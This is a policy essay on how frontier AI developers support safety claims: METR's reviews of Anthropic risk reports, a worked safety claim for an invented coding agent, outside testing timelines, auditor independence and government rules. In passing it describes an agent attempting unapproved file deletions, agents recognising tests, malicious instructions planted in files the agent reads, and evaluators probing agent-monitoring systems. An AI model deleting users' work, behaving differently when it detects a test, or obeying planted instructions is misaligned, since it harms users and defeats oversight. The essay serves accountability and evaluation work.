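Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, made a more basic complaint in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all published test results and concluded that their models' abilities were not too dangerous. Stein-Perlman pointed out that the models often did well on those tests and the companies usually didn't explain why such results indicated safety. A biology score of 70% means little to a reader who doesn't know what experts score or what result would have changed the company's mind. He also thought the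 companies put too little effort into drawing out the models' full abilities, and published too little for outsiders to judge how much ability the tests had missed.

In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) said that on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low. Some of that evidence came from a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". But METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

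### Why companies hold back

A developer would help attackers if it published certain details, such as the wording that got past its filter or a full set of questions and answers on making a pathogen more dangerous.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that specific promises also expose companies to legal risk, but argue that this risk is part of the accountability frameworks are meant to create. They are more sympathetic to vague wording about future safeguards, since nobody knows exactly what the next model will need.

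Candour can also embarrass a company. When Anthropic published its 186-page risk report in August 2026, rud.is picked out the bad news: two of the four risk ratings had got worse, though neither rose above "low", and Anthropic was less confident about automated research because its best tests had become too easy for its models. A company that publishes nothing gives critics much less to quote, but disclosure can earn trust. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*) was at first sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed alarming things that it did not have to.

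These are good reasons to withhold some evidence, but they don't explain the most common omissions. An attacker gains nothing from learning the pass mark, the date of the test or the name of the person who accepted the risk, and a competitor gains very little.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

A claim can also be accurate and still mislead. The August report included a statement about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic tracks this because a company whose models help build their successors may have less and less time to notice a danger. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic crosses its policy's threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

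In the public version of the report, Anthropic called the speed-up significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said there that its central estimate was just below two and more likely to be too high than too low, then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

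In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it understated the acceleration, because most readers would have imagined a figure well below the threshold and would not have guessed that the company thought the figure might be above it.

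METR could not settle the matter precisely either. It later judged that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that the team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Given that uncertainty, "not yet" was too confident. Anthropic could instead have published the two sentences from its private version without revealing any research secrets.

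In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic amended its securities filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. When a threshold depends on what a company expects, two people with the same data can disagree for months about whether the company has crossed it. The company needs to say in advance whose forecast counts and how often it will be updated.

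### What to put in a claim

Two proposed reporting standards would fill many of these gaps. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, covers chemical and biological tests. Developers who follow it report which threat a test relates to, how they built and graded it, how they tried to bring out the model's full ability, how people do on the same test, and how the results led to the conclusion. Audit Cards, which Staufer and colleagues proposed the same year, covers who the testers were, what they examined, what access they had, and what protected their work from interference. Staufer and colleagues found that most existing reports left out conflicts of interest and the level of access.

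Both standards mainly concern evaluations. A public safety claim also has to explain the decision to release, so it needs a few more facts.

A public safety claim should start with the exact version it covers, including the model, filters and permission settings. METR (2026) published its summary of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but says its observations date from 23 September and concern a particular snapshot. Elsewhere, METR calls this snapshot "Model 3 Early". It also refers readers to a newer assessment based on much more internal information. Without these details, a reader would take the summary for METR's latest view of the finished model.

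The company should list the uses that the claim covers and the likely uses that it doesn't. It should define each harm clearly enough for a stranger to decide whether a real incident counts. Many frameworks set their threshold at "meaningful" help to an attacker, and honest people could easily disagree about what that means. If the company can measure the risk, it should give a numerical limit, the date it set that limit, and its best estimate of the risk with a range. Otherwise, it can describe a result that would have stopped the release.

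Readers need to know when the tests were run, how many different tasks they included, and how much effort went into elicitation, such as the tools, number of attempts and computing budget. They also need results with and without safeguards, as the FAR.AI team recommends.

The claim that an independent organisation reviewed a model can describe very different amounts of work. A system card could use the phrase "reviewed by METR" for each of these three reviews. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview, though it could also test the model for ten business days. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked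 only from Anthropic's internal report. They call their review relatively lightweight and disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed it. For the assessment of research speed, by contrast, METR had eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff.

Finally, the claim should include the known gaps, the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk, and the conditions under which the company would withdraw the claim. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail. They also complain that companies revise their frameworks without recording and justifying each change, so outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a weaker promise. A company should keep old versions of its safety claims online for the same reason.

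### The coding agent's claim, rewritten

The company first wanted to promise that its agent would destroy customers' work in at most 1 in 100,000 sessions. It does not have the 300,000 clean sessions which that promise requires, so it has to claim less. With invented but consistent figures, it could publish this:

> This claim covers version 2.3 of our coding agent, with the model, filter, automatic check and permission settings fixed on 1 February, for customers who run one copy on their own software projects with the sandbox and backups on. It does not cover remote databases, medical or industrial systems, or several copies working on the same files. We expect the agent to destroy work by accident in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions, a limit we set on 4 January, before testing. We count a loss if the agent deletes or overwrites something, unless the customer asked for this in their own words,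 and we cannot restore it within an hour. From 1 to 12 February our staff ran 40,000 sessions, each with a different task, and found 80 attempts at unapproved deletion. The automatic check blocked 71, and our backups restored the files in the other nine. Our monitor catches about 80% of the failures that we plant to test it. We also tested for misuse. With its safeguards off, and given a debugger and 200 attempts at each flaw, the model wrote working exploits for 14 of 20 recent software flaws. We decided on 4 January not to release the product if an outside team could get a working exploit from it in 15 working days. In January the team got one on day six. We changed the filter, and the team tried again from 1 to 19 February and got none. The team also hid 1,200 malicious instructions in files that the agent read, and none caused a loss. We paid the team a fixed fee, and it has confirmed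 that this account of the misuse tests is accurate. The agent may have recognised some of our sessions as tests. We have not tested sessions longer than eight hours, and we cannot estimate how often a determined attacker will succeed. Our chief executive, Maria Keller, accepted these risks on 22 February. From 1 March to 31 May we will allow at most 20,000 sessions a day. If the agent fails as often as our limit allows, about two customers a day will lose work. We will suspend it if we confirm more than 14 losses in a week, or if anyone shows us a reliable way past the filter. If we change the model, filter, check or settings, this claim lapses until we have repeated the affected tests.

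A reader can check the main figure. None of the 40,000 sessions ended in a lasting loss that the monitor noticed, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 40,000. The monitor misses a fifth of failures, which raises the limit:

(3 ÷ 40,000) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1 in 10,700

This figure is just within the company's limit of 1 in 10,000. It depends on the assumptions that the test tasks resemble customers' work and that the agent behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test, so the second gap matters less than the first.

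The rule for suspending the agent is also reasonable. If the true loss rate were exactly at the limit, the company would expect 14 losses a week, and it would see more than 14 by chance in roughly four weeks out of ten. If the true rate were half the limit, it would see more than 14 in fewer than one week in a hundred, so the rule would seldom suspend an agent that was well within the limit.

The limited launch could also provide the evidence for the company's original promise. After 15 days at full volume, customers would have run 300,000 sessions. If none had ended in a loss, and customers had noticed and reported every problem, the company could publish the stronger figure.

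Few customers will read all this before subscribing, so the product page can carry a short version, such as "Tested for accidental data loss on ordinary software projects", with a link to the rest. This follows ISO/IEC's advice to name the objective and drop the word "safe".

The sales department will probably object more strongly to admitting that testers got through on day six, since a rival can still call its product "demonstrated to be safe" and look better. This puts the first company that writes this way at a real disadvantage. A common format would remove most of that disadvantage, because buyers would see the same entries for every product and would wonder about any left blank.

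### What may stay private

A company can publish the conclusion of a test without publishing everything that led to it. An auditor who has agreed to confidentiality can check the rest.

| Evidence | What the public should see | What only the auditor needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that worked | How many, how long they took, and whether the company has fixed them | The exact wording and the model's answers |
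| Tests of dangerous knowledge | What they measure, the model's score, and experts' scores | The questions and answers |
| Ordinary test tasks | How many, how the company chose them, and a few retired examples | The full set, because future models might train on published tasks |
| Customers' sessions | Counts of each kind of failure | Samples without identifying details |
| Research speed | The estimate, its range, and the threshold | Training data, internal measurements and methods |

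The last row is the most disputed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that he would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the assessment would not have happened without them.

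The chair of the House of Commons business committee, Liam Byrne, then asked Anthropic for the full text. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused for the company on 4 December. She wrote that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied, under the same title, that these reasons might justify not publishing the material but did not rule out showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

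Byrne has the better argument. Anyone who worries that AI is advancing too fast should be glad that Anthropic doesn't publish instructions for speeding it up, but a committee of MPs wouldn't use them to train models. The report could leak, though the company could reduce that risk by letting members read it in a secure room. An auditor could also check the figures first and tell the committee whether they support METR's conclusions.

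A company that withholds information should tell the public that it has done so, explain why, and say whether its conclusion depends on the missing part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that nothing the companies removed was important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. METR could not say this about the assessment of Anthropic's research speed, so it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can reasonably put more trust in a conclusion when no important evidence has been withheld.

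## Who should check the claim, and how much time do they need?

The coding agent's maker gave an outside team 15 working days to get past its safeguards, and the team succeeded on day six. If the company had allowed only five days, it could have truthfully reported that every attack had failed and launched the product without fixing the weakness. Outside testers of real frontier models have often had little more than a week.

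### How long testers have had

Every row below except the last uses published figures that Michael Chen collected with Claude Opus 4.6 for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, then spot-checked and corrected. The last row comes from METR's summary of its own work.

| Model | Outside tester | Time | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | An earlier checkpoint |
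| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | Checkpoints, the first of them four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | Less than a week | An early snapshot |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Apollo Research | Less than 12 days | Two checkpoints, two days apart |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | Two checkpoints from before release |
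| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | METR | 10 working days | The model, plus Anthropic's own results and answers to questions |

Developers and testers don't always give the same figure for how long testing lasted. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini puts METR's work at 15 days, while METR's report puts it at three weeks. For GPT-5, however, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that no outside tester had continuous access for more than three weeks, which is consistent with METR's figure. These cases may not be typical, because nobody has published a figure for many other models.

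Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it judged that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop. Anthropic reported this in the system card and launched the model. Apollo was right to decline, because most readers would have taken a rushed assessment as approval.

Testers used to have more time. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its launch in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time staff and outside groups had for testing from months to days, and that some testers would have less than a week with o3. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. METR had at least 15 days with o3, so the cuts apparently affected some testers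 more than others.

Since that report, more than a year and a half ago, the published testing windows before launch have mostly stayed short. The bigger change is that some evaluators now also work inside the companies, on questions that don't depend on a launch date. In 2026, METR published the results of two three-week exercises in which its staff looked for ways around the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took eleven weeks.

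### What takes the time

OpenAI's point about efficiency is reasonable for automated tests. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so a fixed set of questions takes hours or days.

Expert attacks take weeks because the attackers have to learn how the product works and build on what they find. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks on GPT-5 with more than 70 experts, though Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, so it was hardly independent. If the attackers succeed, the developer has to fix the fault and let them try again, which is why the coding agent's maker needed a second round of 15 working days.

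Long agent tasks are also hard to speed up. Suppose each attempt takes the agent 30 hours. The testers can run a hundred attempts side by side, but none will finish sooner, and the testers will want to read the results before they design the next round. If they need two days for that, five rounds take:

5 × (1.25 days + 2 days) ≈ 16 days

Trials with human volunteers take even longer. The chatbot trial described earlier would take a month, regardless of how many computers the developer had, plus time to recruit volunteers and analyse the results.

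According to AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations that Chen quotes, testers often need at least 20 working days for a substantially new system. None of the tests in the table lasted that long. METR's test of GPT-5 came closest, at about 15 working days.

### Why the number of days is a poor measure

A rule that counted only days of access would sometimes reward testing that the public can't check. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that an outside tester had more than five weeks with Grok 4, including a version without safety training or filters, and that xAI released the same version that went through the final tests. As described, this is better than anything in the table. But xAI did not name the tester and released the model without a safety report, so the public had no way to check the work.

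Testers also need the version that will be released. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Early access leaves time to fix faults, but testers should repeat their most important tests on the release version. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it, and that good software could make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Testers of the coding agent therefore need the whole product.

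Testers also need a version without the safeguards, or they may spend their three weeks testing the filters instead of the model. OpenAI gave some testers of GPT-5 a version with the filters off and a helpful-only version. Google gave its testers Gemini 2.5 Pro with the filters off.

Some facts are only in the company's records. METR could not have learned from testing the model, however long it had, that Anthropic's private risk report was less confident about research speed than the public one. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see the material withheld from the public.

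OpenAI's outside testers finished their work on GPT-5 only after OpenAI had started using the model widely within the company. OpenAI could still consider their results before the public launch, but the results came too late for the decision about internal use.

A promise to the coding agent's testers should therefore list what they will get: the release version with everything switched on, the same version with the safeguards off, the log of incidents from internal use, and enough time to repeat any failed test after a fix. It would also help to set a minimum number of days, because a company in a hurry could otherwise decide that very little time was enough.

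### Who could do the checking

| Checker | Independence | Skill | Security | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Very little, because their employer wants to launch | They know the system best and can see everything | Nobody new learns the company's secrets | Their managers decide |
| Paid contractors | Limited, if the developer chooses and pays them | They can hire specialists quickly | Their contract sets the rules | Their contract sets the rules |
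| Nonprofit evaluators | Better, if others pay them, but they need the developer's permission to see anything | Strong in a few subjects, with few people | They have valuable access and smaller security teams | Often good, after the developer has removed secrets |
| Government institutes | No product to sell, but ministers may apply pressure | They can draw on secret knowledge about weapons | Governments have long experience with secrets | They may prefer to keep findings confidential |
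| An industry body | Doubtful, if the developers fund and run it | It could pool experts and compare companies | It would hold several rivals' secrets in one place | Its members would have to agree on the rules |

No row in the table is good in every column, so it makes sense to divide the work. The coding agent's own engineers should run the automated tests, because they can run them fastest and repeat them after every change. Outsiders should carry out the attacks, because that is where the company has the most to gain from a weak effort. Somebody who answers to neither group should check that the published claim matches the evidence.

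Payment is the hardest part to arrange. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning a tester who works inside the company. Accenture will attack new models, assess their behaviour and test the safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic itself is paying for the evaluation, and Accenture already runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, so Accenture could lose both a client and a supplier if its report is critical. Anthropic acknowledges that the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments, but neither arrangement exists yet.

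The coding agent's maker reduced this problem by paying its outside team a fixed fee, whether or not the team got through. The team may still have hoped for another contract. If several developers paid into a fund and an independent board chose the testers, no single developer could punish a team for bad news by hiring another team.

Google also pays its outside testers, according to the Future of Life Institute. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study of research speed, though it accepted free use of the models. In August, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. That funding makes it much less dependent on any one developer's money, but it still depends on the developers for access.

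Elon Musk wants AI companies, including several Chinese ones, to test one another's models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Rivals have the skill to find faults and good reason to look hard for them. But they would also have a reason to exaggerate what they found, and few companies would want a competitor to study an unreleased model.

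Security also includes containment. UK AISI's incident with Claude Mythos 5 showed that testing a model can still be dangerous when a skilled outsider does it.

### Four levels of assurance

A short test by outsiders and a long inspection can both lead to a favourable report, so a reader needs to know which one produced it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which describe how confident an auditor can be. Several of these researchers work for organisations that test or audit AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more audits being done. The levels are still useful because they tie the strength of a conclusion to the access the auditor had.

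**Level 1, limited assurance,** usually takes a few weeks to a few months and focuses on one system. The auditors use several versions of the model, switch its filters on and off, and interview key staff. They still take much of what the company tells them on trust.

**Level 2, moderate assurance,** takes months and covers the company's practices as well. The auditors can remove every safeguard, see samples of training logs and records of decisions, and repeat some of the company's tests to confirm it ran them as described. They also compare the audited model with the one customers get.

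**Level 3, high assurance,** is a commitment of several years, with full access to every model and the authority to examine anything.

**Level 4, very high assurance,** is continuous and designed to detect deliberate deception. It includes checks on the computing hardware, unannounced inspections, and several audit teams that don't rely on one another.

Brundage and colleagues thought in January that developers could already reach the first level and could reach the second by mid-2026. They estimated early 2027 for the third and late 2027 for the fourth, if large investments began soon. They recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

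UK AISI's three days with Opus 4.6 were too short for even the first level. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were closer to the second level, with about 15 interviews and plenty of internal data. But METR was studying only one question. Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

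At the two lower levels, auditors can catch honest mistakes but will probably miss fraud. If the coding agent's maker hid its worst test results, a level 1 auditor would most likely never find out. The company could also pass an audit in March and loosen the filter in April, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

### The Hassabis proposal and the industry's version

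In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a permanent reviewer for frontier models. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a body funded by the industry and modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations expect its tests to cover dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Developers would submit their models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks.

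Hassabis proposed, in text quoted by Marcus, that developers share their models "up to 30 days before release", but Fortune (2026) reported this as at least 30 days. Read literally, Hassabis's wording sets a maximum, so a developer could comply by handing over its model three days before launch. A 30-day minimum would be a real improvement on the recent record, because it would give testers 20 to 22 working days.

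Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal agency like the FAA, with the power to block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hassabis's voluntary stage would let the body find out whether its tests work before any launch depended on them, but a developer with a worrying model could withhold it from the reviewers.

A reader replying to Marcus raised a different problem. Developers who know the tests in advance can train their models to pass, as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test. But if the tests are secret, a developer that fails can call the reviewers unaccountable. The body could mostly avoid both outcomes by keeping only the current questions secret.

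By September the plan had changed. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reported talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. OpenAI confirmed the next day that the three companies were working on the body, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that they planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027.

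In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) writes that the authority would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has yet explained how it would enforce any of this. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

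The comparison with FINRA is rather weak without a government supervisor. Stockbrokers can't easily ignore FINRA, because the SEC backs it. A developer might leave the planned authority if it disliked a ruling. The authority could still usefully get rivals to report the same facts in the same format, but it would be a poor final judge of its own members' products. Brundage and colleagues propose a stronger body, an "auditor of auditors" that could take away an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval.

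### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-person METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and share reasoned conclusions about it.

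METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. This is a clear improvement on at least one of METR's earlier reviews, over which Anthropic kept a veto. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

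The weak point is that Anthropic decides which information falls into the categories, as EconoTimes notes. An independent arbitrator could settle disputes without making secrets public, but the announced terms don't include one.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked on its heavily redacted study of research speed from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR had given Anthropic the right to redact any non-public information from that study, which is much broader than the October categories. If METR's next report on the subject has gaps as large, the narrower categories will have made little difference.

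Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because a bank can't remove its examiners, while Anthropic invited METR and could presumably withdraw the invitation. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their access and independence.

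### Capture, leaks and delay

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to Anthropic, with friendships that would disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

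METR's published record is evidence against the claim that it tells Anthropic what Anthropic wants to hear. In May METR publicly faulted Anthropic's February risk report, and in November it disputed part of the August one. But SE Gyges is right that METR has no authority to stop a launch, though it can embarrass Anthropic, which is useful.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology made a similar point to Rubio-Licht. Outside testers can find faults, but they can't change a company's behaviour unless somebody requires it to fix them. She also wants measurement standards and a way to tell the right outsiders about a failed check.

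The auditors may not know how to do the job yet, either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. An AI auditor often has to make a judgement that other experts would dispute, whereas an accountant can check a company's books against accepted rules. This is a strong reason to publish the evidence as well as the verdict. That reason applies less to the coding agent's main claim, since anyone with the session records can count the lost files.

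Leaks are a more practical worry, because attackers who want a developer's secrets may find a small evaluator easier to attack. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes it lost no sensitive information in either incident, but it called both near-misses and spent more on security. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the developer's own laptops and premises, as the METR team at Anthropic does, so that fewer secrets leave the developer's premises. This protects the developer well but makes the evaluators more dependent on it.

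Delay has a cost that the coding agent's maker can estimate. Four extra weeks of outside testing would cost $40 million at the rate of $10 million a week used earlier. If a serious fault would cause $400 million of harm, the testing pays for itself only if it has at least this chance of finding one:

$40 million ÷ $400 million = 10%

If the outsiders start on earlier checkpoints while the company is still doing its own tests, they may need only one more week with the release version. That would cut the extra cost to $10 million and the break-even chance to 2.5%. But the company would have to give them access before it knew whether the model was any good, and they would spend part of their time testing versions that no customer ever used.

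## What do governments require before release?

A government can make a developer publish a safety policy, publish a report on each model, test the model, submit to an outside audit, or get permission to launch. American state laws rely mostly on published policies and reports. The European Union also requires testing, and China comes close to requiring permission, though mainly to control the content chatbots produce.

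### The European Union requires tests but not approval

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Its strictest duties for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate such a model, including by attacking it, and must reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold, but doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch it.

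Article 55 does not specify when the evaluation must take place. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is much more specific. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

Before placing a model on the EU market, a signatory carries out a full risk assessment. It covers at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The company compares the results with limits set in its own safety framework and may "only proceed" if it finds the risks acceptable. It must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the company searched early and found nobody suitable.

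The company then describes all this in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report is due by the launch, but the full version can follow up to 15 business days later if the company is acting in good faith and has sent an interim report. The assessment itself must still come before the launch. After the launch, the company monitors the model, reports incidents, and updates the Model Reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

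The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

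The EU's rules come closest, among Western rules now in force, to requiring companies to demonstrate safety before release. Their main weakness is that each company sets its own limits. Officials can object to a lenient limit, but they often won't see the evidence until customers already have the model. The rules also apply only to models placed on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a company keeps entirely for its own use.

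### California, New York and Illinois require disclosure

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a safety framework. Every frontier developer must publish a short report on a new model "before, or concurrently with, deploying" it. In that report, the larger developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outsiders were involved.

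SB 53 requires testing only indirectly. A company must publish a framework describing how it assesses its models for catastrophic risk, and must then follow it. Skipping a month of testing promised in the framework would break the law, but a company could comply with very little testing if that was all it had promised. SB 53 does not forbid the release of an unsafe model. Its penalties, up to $1 million per violation, are for breaking the duties to publish, report and follow the framework.

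SB 53 does deal well with misleading labels. A developer "deploys" a model when it makes it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If the law had been in force in March 2025, Google would have needed a report to release its "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro.

New York's legislature went further in 2025, passing a version of the RAISE Act that barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended law drops the ban and largely adopts California's text, including the timing of the report. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

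The ban would have been hard to apply because a developer would have had to guess what a court might later call unreasonable. But it would have made an unsafe release illegal even if the company had published every required document.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An annual audit doesn't have to come before any particular launch, and the law apparently leaves the release decision to the developer.

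California is also trying to improve the supply of outside checkers. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors.

Suppose the maker of the coding agent trained its own frontier model and earns $300 million a year. It is too small for California's framework requirement, so its report needs only basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Even a larger company would not have to test whether the agent wrongly deletes files, the harm in the maker's main claim. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, and deleted files will hardly ever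 do that much harm. The maker's tests of whether attackers can get working exploits from the agent are much more relevant to the law.

### China assesses public services before launch

In China, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, before offering a chatbot to the public. Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, imposes this requirement on services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Officials review the application and can withhold registration, so in practice the system works much like licensing, although the article doesn't mention a licence.

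The technical standard for the assessment, first issued in February 2024, sets pass marks. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set it should answer, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

These figures mainly concern content, such as political speech, discrimination and violations of people's rights. A service could give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass. That rate may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but it would be far too high for working exploits. The measures also don't cover a model that a company uses but doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. Chinese officials can stop launches, a power Western governments mostly lack, but they use it largely to control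 content.

### Washington asks for tests

The US federal government tests frontier models only if their developers agree. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered a testing framework on 2 June 2026 and that the White House finished it by the August deadline. Before a model is released, the tests measure how well it can carry out cyberattacks. They don't cover biological weapons or an agent that damages its own user's files.

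The government can also apply pressure informally, as it did in June when it asked OpenAI to slow the release of GPT-5.6. A company that hopes for government contracts may find such a request hard to refuse. The request has no published criteria, so neither the company nor the public can tell what evidence would satisfy the officials, and the company has no way to appeal.

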